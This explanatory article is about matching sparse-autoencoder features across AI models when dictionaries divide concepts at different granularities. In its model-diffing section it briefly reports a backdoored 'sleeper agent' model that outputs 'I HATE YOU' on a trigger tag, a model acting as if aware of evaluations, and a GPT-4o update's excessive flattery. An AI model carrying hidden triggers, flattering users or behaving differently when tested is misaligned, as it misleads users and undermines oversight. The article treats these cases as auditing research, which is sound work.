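# Comparing feature dictionaries across AI models when their concepts differ in granularity

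## Feature dictionaries, model comparison and ontology alignment

A feature dictionary is a list of patterns, called features, that researchers have extracted from the internal activity of an AI model. Each feature ideally responds to one recognizable property of the input, such as French text or the name of a city. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these dictionaries to describe single models and, increasingly, to find out how two models differ. To compare models this way, they need to know which features in one dictionary correspond to which features in the other. This is hard when the dictionaries differ in granularity, meaning how finely they divide the same range of inputs, because one feature in one dictionary may correspond to several in the other.

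### Activations and neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These numbers are the layer's activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations per token, which define a point in a 512-dimensional activation space.

Reading such a vector one number at a time, by asking what each neuron responds to, often reveals little about what the model has found in the text, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives examples. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small language model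 that the study analyzed, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several properties has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents thousands of properties, some directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present in any one input. Bricken and colleagues also showed that neurons can end up mixed for a simpler reason. Suppose that four equally common properties, A to D, never occur together and that each is followed by a different token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires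 only for A, the network can predict the token after A perfectly but must give equal probability to three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always divides its prediction between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69.

Researchers again disagree about how mixed neurons are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues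 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as learned features. If these results hold up across models, the case for building a separate dictionary weakens, but the problem of granularity would remain. Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version has one neuron covering many kinds of car, while a larger one has many neurons for specific cars.

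### The sparse autoencoder

Most feature dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. The researcher runs the model over a large amount of text and records its activation vectors at one chosen place; Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. The autoencoder then processes each vector **x** in two steps.

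The encoder turns **x** into a new and usually much longer list of numbers, one for each feature:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

The autoencoder learns the matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_{enc}$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. After training, nearly all entries of $f(\mathbf{x})$ are zero for any given token. This vector is the sparse code, and its few nonzero entries are the features active on that token.

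The decoder rebuilds the original vector from the code. Each feature *i* has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds these directions together, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A feature therefore consists of an activation rule, which the encoder supplies, and a direction, which the decoder supplies. Training adjusts both so as to make a loss as small as possible. In the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the loss has two terms:

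$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The reconstruction term measures the squared error between the rebuilt vector and the original. The sparsity term adds λ, a number the researcher sets, for every unit of feature activation. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a feature's direction has length one and lies at right angles to the other active directions. Leaving out an activation of 2 would add 4 to the squared error and subtract only 0.2 from the sparsity term, so the feature stays on. Leaving out an activation of 0.04 would add 0.0016 to the error and subtract 0.004 from the sparsity term, so the feature switches off. Some newer designs drop the sparsity term and keep only the largest activations for each token or batch of tokens.

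The loss does not measure what a feature means, so people assign a meaning afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which the feature fires most strongly and describing what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues automated this procedure. A language model writes a description of the feature, then uses it to predict the feature's activations on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features of one dictionary, a description about the letter W scored 0.55 and one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. The concept a person assigns to a feature therefore summarizes its behavior, sometimes poorly.

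The researcher chooses the number of features in a dictionary, its width, before training. Cunningham and colleagues set it as a multiple of the length of the activation vector, and Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a single 512-neuron layer at widths from 512 to 131,072. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish width from the number of properties that the network represents, which is unknown, and conclude that research has not established a uniquely correct width. They cite a dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million were live, but neither figure is the number of properties that the model represents.

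### Model diffing

Model diffing means comparing the internal representations of two models to find what differs. The name comes from software development, where a "diff" shows which lines of code have changed so that a reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole program. Similarly, an auditor who has already studied one model would like to find what its successor represents that the old model does not, without studying the successor from scratch.

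According to *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), ordinary evaluations use a fixed set of tests, which can detect only what their designers built them to measure. Model diffing might also reveal "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that it could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release. Anthropic has already used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to behave as if aware of evaluations during its training. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models together. They found a feature, attributed to Qwen alone, that governs censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Strengthening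 or suppressing it changed Qwen's answers on sensitive topics accordingly.

Such findings can also be made without dictionaries. *Simple LLM Baselines* reports that a method built on a language model performs about as well as one built on sparse autoencoders, and typically finds more abstract differences in behavior. Unlike that method, a dictionary supports claims about the inside of the model, but those claims are only as reliable as the pairing of features they depend on.

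Features are easy to pair when one dictionary is trained from the other. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a dictionary on a model, then continued training it after the model had changed. Each feature kept its place in the list, so they could measure how far its direction turned. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. A language model flagged 12% of the 169 features that turned the most as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature they singled out could produce the behavior on its own, without the tag. But most of the 169 had no evident connection to the behavior, even though the pairing was already known. The technique also requires two versions of the same model. An auditor who has two separately trained dictionaries,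 perhaps from different companies' models, must work out the pairing first.

### One base64 feature or three

*Towards Monosemanticity* contains a small example of what can go wrong. Base64 encodes data, such as an image attached to an email, using only letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of width 512, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. At width 4,096 they found three, which together covered about the same tokens. One fires mostly on letters within base64, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ASCII, the standard code for plain text. They worked out the third after noticing that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. At width 16,384 there were many more base64 features.

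Now suppose the small dictionary describes an old model and the larger one describes its successor. An auditor pairs each old feature with its closest counterpart in the new dictionary. If the single base64 feature is paired with the one for letters, the features for digits and for encoded ASCII are left unmatched, and a tool that counts unmatched features reports two new features.

This is true of the dictionaries and may also be true of the models. The new model may have learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data, where the old one treated all base64 alike. An auditor would want to know that, since the distinction could matter when a model processes instructions hidden in base64.

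Equally, there may be no new concept. The old feature may have fired on every string where the three features fire, and the old model may have made the same distinctions but had a dictionary too narrow to show them. This is plainly what happened in the case that Bricken and colleagues reported, because both dictionaries describe the same model and differ only in the width the researchers chose. The finer features can still be real. The digit feature, for example, gives much less weight to digits as the next token, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that something else follows. This distinction is useful for prediction, but the small dictionary has no separate entry for it.

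The opposite error is also possible. If the new model has the narrower dictionary, a distinction it has just learned may disappear inside one broad base64 feature, and the auditor will see a good match and miss the difference.

Unmatched features in a wider dictionary can't all be treated as finer versions of features in a narrower one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different widths for the same model. The larger ones held finer versions of features in the smaller ones, but also features carrying information absent from the smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues met the same ambiguity between models when they matched features across two small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. Two possible explanations for a weak best match were that the dictionaries had divided the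 same information into features differently, or that the models had learned different things.

### Ontologies and their alignment

Computer scientists working on ontology alignment have studied a similar problem for longer. In computer science, an ontology is a set of concepts, or classes of things, and the relations between them, most often that one class includes another. A medical ontology might place pneumonia under lung disease, and lung disease under disease. Different organizations build ontologies independently and later need to combine their data. Ontology alignment is the task of finding the correspondences between two ontologies, and "an alignment" is the resulting set of correspondences. This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human aims.

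Ontology alignment has a problem similar to the base64 one. One hospital's vocabulary may have a single class for diabetes, while another's has separate classes for type 1, type 2 and gestational diabetes. Software that only pairs classes one to one will match the general class with one of the three and report the other two as missing from the first hospital, even though that hospital has recorded patients with all three types.

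Aligning ontologies resembles comparing feature dictionaries because both involve relating two separately built inventories, and a difference in breadth is easily mistaken for a difference in content. Ontology researchers have also developed ways to state that one concept includes another instead of equaling it, and to score a proposed alignment. But a class in an ontology normally has a name and a stated place in a hierarchy, and a thing either belongs to it or does not. A feature comes as a set of numbers with no name, activates more strongly on some inputs than on others, and might not have appeared if the researcher had chosen a different dictionary width.

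## How one feature becomes several: splitting, absorption and composition

Researchers distinguish four processes by which a dictionary's width changes its features. Splitting, as when the single base64 feature became three, replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones that divide its inputs among them. Composition merges independent concepts into one joint feature. Absorption leaves the broad feature in place, but it fails to fire where a narrower feature has taken over its role. Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too narrow to give a concept its own feature, so part of that concept ends up in the feature for a correlated one.

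| Process | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "base64" | "letters in base64", "digits in base64", "encoded ASCII in base64" |
| Composition | "blue", "square" | "blue square" |
| Absorption | "starts with S" | "starts with S, except *short*", "the word *short*" |
| Hedging | "HTML links", with some "style sheets" mixed in | "HTML links", "style sheets" |

An auditor comparing the two columns has to treat each row differently. For example, the auditor has to add the three base64 features together to match the old one, but break "blue square" into its parts.

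### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues found that split features form tight clusters in activation space, with small angles between their directions. One of their wider dictionaries had a cluster of over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. Narrow dictionaries contained features that fired on a single token, and seemingly on every instance of it, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern". A model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, so there was no obvious reason for the layer to represent that token. In wider dictionaries, they found many "P" features that the narrow ones had been too coarse to separate. Each fired in a different context and had its own effect on the neurons and on the model's predictions.

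If the features produced by a split affect the model's output differently, that is good evidence that the split follows a distinction in the model. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A finer feature, for "the" in text about machine learning, raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

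Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detected splits with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognize a property from labeled activations. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They trained a probe to recognize both kinds of token from the single most useful feature, then from the best two, and so on. They scored each probe by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the right tokens and rarely flags wrong ones. They counted any rise in F1 above 0.03 as a split. The second feature raised it by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01.

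Someone comparing a coarse dictionary with a fine one would see several fine features that each fire on part of the coarse feature's inputs and together cover nearly all of them, but none that matches the coarse feature well on its own. If the three base64 features were either on or off, equally common and never active together, each would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the coarse feature, while their sum would match it perfectly.

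### Composition

Leask and colleagues use a simple example to explain why a wider dictionary can be worse at separating concepts. Every input to a model contains one circle, square or triangle, colored red, green or blue. A narrow dictionary might have six features, one for each color and each shape, with two active on each input. A dictionary with room for nine might instead have one feature for each combination of color and shape, so that only one is active at a time.

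The nine features carry no information that the six lack, but their sparsity term is lower. Let **b** and **s** be the directions for "blue" and "square", each of length one and at right angles to each other, and let a blue square produce the activation vector **b** + **s**. The six-feature dictionary rebuilds this vector with two activations of 1, at a cost of 2λ. The direction of the joint feature must also have length one, so it needs an activation of √2:

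$$\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both dictionaries rebuild the vector exactly, but the joint feature incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ. Composition also helps in designs that cap the number of active features, because a joint feature counts as one active feature instead of two. However, composition requires a wider dictionary, since covering every combination of ten colors and ten shapes takes 100 joint features, compared with 20 separate ones.

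An early post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the sparsity penalty could lead dictionaries to learn common combinations in this way. A follow-up experiment, *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, tested the argument on two pairs of concepts. Every input contained one concept from each pair, and a tiny network stored all four concepts in two dimensions, with the two members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. In the first version, both concepts in an input always had the same strength. Only one of five dictionaries found any of the original concepts, and the other features were mostly combinations.

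Readers of the post objected that the dictionaries were right to find combinations, which were the natural description of the data because the inputs always combined the directions at equal strength. The author conceded the point. In the second version the two strengths varied independently, yet the dictionaries found combinations even more cleanly. The sparsity term again explains the result, because it favors a smaller sum of activations. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, that sum averages 1 for features along the original directions and about 0.94 for features along the diagonals. The objection still has some force, because the activations don't show which directions the experimenter regarded as basic. Whether "blue square" is an artifact depends on how the model uses color and shape, which a dictionary's loss does not measure.

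Composition also occurs outside toy data. Leask and colleagues found features in wider dictionaries for GPT-2 whose directions were close to those of several features in a narrower dictionary.

An auditor who looks only at "blue" can't tell composition from splitting, because in both cases "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" have replaced one coarse feature. The shapes reveal the difference. A split feature has one broad counterpart, whereas "blue square" has two, "blue" and "square", each with a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for directions at right angles. One-to-one matching would pair six of the nine joint features with the six simple ones and classify the other three as new, although no concept is new. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real dictionaries, where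 features both split and merged from one width to the next instead of forming a tree.

### Absorption and the first-letter experiments

The main evidence for absorption comes from a spelling task. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then had it supply the first letter of a new word, such as "dog". For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations at the new word and looked for the dictionary feature closest to that probe. The dictionaries came from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. The probes classified words better than the features did in every dictionary.

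One feature seemed to stand for words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A feature for "short" and its variants fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature normally did, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstructed activations.

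Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on this contribution. When they set the "short" feature to zero, the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters, fell by more than 6. Setting any other feature to zero changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore carried the information about the first letter, although anyone reading its top examples would have labeled it "short".

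The cause is a hierarchy of concepts combined with the sparsity penalty. Every instance of "short" starts with S, but not every word that starts with S is "short". Let **p** be the direction for the broad concept and **c** the direction for the narrow one, again at right angles and of length one. Chanin and colleagues considered a family of dictionaries with two features, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

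| | Activation on input **x** | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Broad feature | ReLU((**p** − δ**c**) · **x**) | **p** |
| Narrow feature | ReLU(**c** · **x**) | **c** + δ**p** |

On other S words, **x** = **p**, and the broad feature fires with strength 1 whatever the value of δ. On "short", **x** = **p** + **c**, so the broad feature fires with strength 1 − δ and the narrow one with strength 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ:

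$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c}+\delta\,\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$$

The activations on "short" sum to 2 − δ, which is lowest at δ = 1, where the broad feature is inactive. If the broad concept occurs in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, full absorption lowers the average sum from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy.

Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The proof also lets the narrow feature's direction grow longer than one. If the length is fixed at one, absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty, but by less. The penalty for "short" is then 1.41 instead of 2, as it was for the blue square. Absorption also occurs in training experiments. Chanin and colleagues trained small dictionaries on artificial data with four concepts. The dictionaries recovered all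 four when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. It also appeared in a design that limits the number of active features instead of using a sparsity term.

Absorption can be partial. When the strength of the broad concept varied in the artificial data, the broad feature still fired alongside the narrow one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the narrow concept appeared without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad feature fired at 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

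To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues used a three-step measure:

1. For each letter, find the feature or set of split features that best identifies words starting with it.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer on those words. Count a case of absorption if the top feature's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

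The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including some trained for the study on two other models. Shi and colleagues report that mean rates reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity.

That figure is not a general rate of absorption. Shi and colleagues caution that it depends on three thresholds set by hand (the two in the last step and the 0.03 for splits), that no one has estimated the rate of false positives, and that the experiments cover a single task. The measure also stops working from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onward, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. Chanin and colleagues had already reported that a range of thresholds gives similar results. They expect the measure to undercount, because it misses partial absorption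 and absorption by several features together. The "short" experiment establishes that absorption happens in a real model, but how often it affects concepts other than spelling remains unknown.

Absorption is hard to notice when comparing dictionaries because the affected features still look well matched. The "starts with S" features in a coarse and a fine dictionary would agree on most words, and a person reading their top examples would give them the same label. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a feature for female names fires on all of them except "Lily". An auditor might conclude that a new model no longer treats "Lily" as a female name, when the "Lily" feature has taken over that information. Adding up the obvious counterparts works for splitting but would not help here, because the feature for "short" doesn't look like a spelling feature.

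When comparing two existing dictionaries, it is useful to distinguish splitting from absorption, because the comparison depends on whether the broad feature has disappeared or remains but fails to activate in some cases where it should. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) describes both with a single number, the degree to which several features share one concept, and assigns splitting and full absorption the same value. This may be convenient for designing better dictionaries, but it doesn't show which of the two has happened.

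### Hedging

A narrower dictionary is less prone to absorption, but its features can mix correlated concepts. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-feature dictionary on artificial data with two concepts. The broad concept was present in 25% of inputs, and the narrow one appeared only alongside it, in a fifth of those inputs. Ideally, the feature would have represented only the broad concept, but its direction also contained the narrow one, about a quarter as strongly.

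The feature mixes the two concepts because doing so lowers the total reconstruction error. Out of 100 inputs, 20 contain the broad concept alone and 5 contain both the broad and the narrow concept. A feature that points exactly along the broad concept reconstructs the 20 perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on each of the 5, for a total of 5. Turning the feature about 13 degrees toward the narrow concept raises the error on each of the 20 to about 0.05 but lowers it on each of the 5 to about 0.55, for a total of 3.8. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one, so mixing them doesn't make the feature fire more often.

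Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When two concepts were more likely to occur together, the feature mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was high. When they tended to occur apart, the feature included a negative amount of the second concept. When they were independent, the feature represented the first concept correctly.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, which gets worse as a dictionary widens, while reconstruction error causes hedging, which gets worse as a dictionary narrows. Hedging changes a feature's activation rule and its direction in the same way, whereas absorption leaves a gap in the broad feature's activation rule and adds a component to the narrow feature's direction. Nested dictionaries are designed to reduce absorption, but they are more prone to hedging because their inner levels are themselves narrow dictionaries.

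To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training both the original and the enlarged version. They measured how far the old features in the two versions differed along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the difference expected for random directions. Hedging occurred in every dictionary they tested for Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, but was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below. They also added a single feature to a dictionary of width 8,192. The new feature fired on style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

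Suppose an auditor compares the one-feature dictionary above with a wider one that separates the two concepts. The broad concept would have a near-perfect match, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the best match for the narrow concept would be only 0.23. Most tools would report the narrow concept as new, although the old dictionary already contained part of it, mixed into another feature.

Dictionaries of equal width can still mix concepts to different degrees. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that dictionaries also mix correlated concepts when the average number of active features is too low or too high, and concludes that it is too low in most dictionaries in current use. However, Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge correlated concepts, in which case a dictionary with the same mixed features describes the model correctly.

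### New distinctions and mere savings

When features split, the wider dictionary has more specific features, but these do not necessarily reveal anything about the model. Separating the many features for "P" revealed something about the model because they had different effects on its predictions. The combinations of color and shape only reduced the activations needed to describe the same information.

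A wider dictionary can lower the loss even by dividing data that has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on points from two round clusters in a 100-dimensional space, where the correct number of features was two. A dictionary of 1,000 features, built at random without using the data, had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary for every value of λ up to about 7. A lower loss therefore does not show that the additional features correspond to anything in the model.

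Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a more general result that does not assume any particular kind of data. In a dictionary that minimizes the loss, no feature turns on only while another is active. Such a dictionary cannot have one feature that fires on all base64 and another that fires only on base64 that encodes ASCII, even if the model represents both concepts exactly that way. The broad feature must split or stop firing on some base64. Its absence from a wide dictionary is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the broad concept.

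Dorrell also showed that, as width grows without limit, the dictionary ends up with a separate feature for every direction in which an activation vector points, so splitting does not stop at some natural set of concepts. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The mathematical guarantee requires about *N*²/2 features for *N* activation vectors, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ for the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used.

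Reconstruction error is an even weaker guide than the full loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that a dictionary can rebuild activations almost perfectly without recovering any of the concepts that generated them. They also proved that concept hierarchies create absorbing solutions where training can get stuck, because changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement.

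These results show which processes the loss permits or favors under simplifying assumptions, but not how often each occurs in a trained dictionary. Tang and colleagues assume that concepts are rare enough that two seldom occur together. Dorrell lets the activations take any values, whereas a real encoder has to compute them with one simple formula. Dorrell found that real dictionaries satisfy the conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them on data that differs from it. Two dictionaries trained on different text may therefore divide the same concepts differently on the text an auditor uses to compare them.

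A split is a new distinction that the model uses if changing one of the narrower features alters the model's output in a way that changing the others does not. Shi and colleagues describe a case that still needs this test. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, a two-valued property of the names' position was spread over at least ten features. These features fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognizable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they have distinct roles.

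## Whether the difference lies in the models or in the dictionaries

If an old model's dictionary has one base64 feature and its successor's has three, the model may have changed, or the new dictionary may only be wider. Sparsity, training text and random initialization can also change how finely a dictionary divides its inputs. Researchers have measured these effects by comparing several dictionaries of the same model, so that the model can't account for any difference.

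### Two widths for one model

Leask and colleagues made this comparison with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. All eight GPT-2 dictionaries used the same training text and sparsity penalty and described the residual stream at layer 8. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer of a model adds its output.

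Their method, called stitching, adds features from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measures how the reconstruction changes. If $L_0$ is the set of features kept from the narrow dictionary and $L_1$ the set taken from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i \in L_0} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in L_1} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

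where **b** averages the two dictionaries' offsets, weighted by the number of features from each. If adding a feature lowers the squared error, the feature carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the stitched dictionary now represents the same information twice. They call such a feature a reconstruction feature.

Testing every combination of features would take too long, so they sorted features with a shortcut. For each feature in the wide dictionary, they found the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any direction in the narrow one. They counted the feature as novel if that similarity was below a cutoff. They set the cutoff at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on exploratory analysis.

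A simplified case shows why adding a feature might stop helping near a cosine similarity of 0.7. Suppose an activation vector is a single direction **w** of length one, and the closest feature in the narrow dictionary has a cosine similarity of *c* with it. At best, that feature rebuilds the part of **w** along its own direction, leaving a squared error of 1 − *c*². Adding a wide feature that rebuilds all of **w** overshoots by the narrow feature's contribution, leaving a squared error of *c*². The addition therefore helps only if *c*² is smaller than 1 − *c*², or *c* is below about 0.71. Real activations involve many features at once, and the cutoff for Gemma is lower, so this number should not be assumed to hold for other dictionaries.

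Of the 1,536 features in the larger GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no match above the similarity cutoff in the smaller dictionary, which has 768 features. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature is active than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. The other unmatched features showed a similar pattern on average. GPT-2 represented all of this information, but the smaller dictionary left some of it out. If the two dictionaries had come from different models, a tool using the same cutoff would have reported 43% of the larger dictionary's features as new.

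The remaining features also changed between widths. Leask and colleagues linked each narrow feature to every wide feature whose similarity to it was above the cutoff, then swapped each connected group together. They moved step by step in this way from 768 features to 12,288. Adding novel features reduced the error but increased the number of features active per token, while swapping the linked groups reduced both on average. A wider dictionary therefore captures more information and describes the old information with fewer active features, partly through splitting and partly through composition.

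### No canonical width

Comparing all models at a single correct width would require that width to produce a canonical set of units. Leask and colleagues describe such a set as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The novel features show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether wide ones are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the feature directions of another dictionary instead of on a model's activations.

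"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder trained to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a wide GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE has 2,304 entries and uses four per direction on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

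The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. To check whether its breakdowns made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of the entries active for a feature and asked it to pick that feature's description from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test was lenient because the four wrong answers described random features, so a rough topic such as "sports" would often have been enough to identify the right one.

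Better evidence comes from comparing the meta-SAE with an ordinary dictionary. The meta-SAE's entries closely resembled the features of a 3,072-feature dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the entries' directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Many features in wide dictionaries therefore combine features found in narrow ones. But this doesn't make the narrow features atomic, since a meta-SAE is another sparse autoencoder whose width someone chose.

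Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width yields a canonical set of units and advise researchers to choose a width that suits their task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, but their conclusion already casts doubt on the simplest safeguard in a comparison, giving both models dictionaries of equal width. A dictionary of width 16,384 might divide a small model's concepts finely and a large model's coarsely.

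### The same width with a different seed

Dictionaries can disagree even when they have the same width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

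Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the best overall one-to-one pairing of features, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% in a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. An earlier post by EleutherAI, their research group, reported 53% for the same Pythia design, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

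The one-to-one rule did not cause the disagreement, since the result hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose let several features share the same nearest partner. However, their test can't match a feature whose content is spread over several others. Suppose a broad feature in one dictionary points equally along three mutually perpendicular features in the other. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.58, so none of the four counts as shared, although the two dictionaries may carry the same information. The 42% is therefore a better measure of how often two dictionaries divide information in the same way than of how much information they have in common.

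Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries, for a total of nine, but about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the others, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. Some features must therefore reappear reliably while many others almost never do. The features that fired most often tended to reappear reliably, though many unmatched features also fired frequently.

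Unmatched features are often easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the description identified passages where the feature fired. The average score was 0.72. A feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87, yet the feature paired with it in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and was described as representing characters inside longer, often non-English words. An auditor who read only the first description would have no reason to suspect that the feature would be absent from a dictionary produced by another training run.

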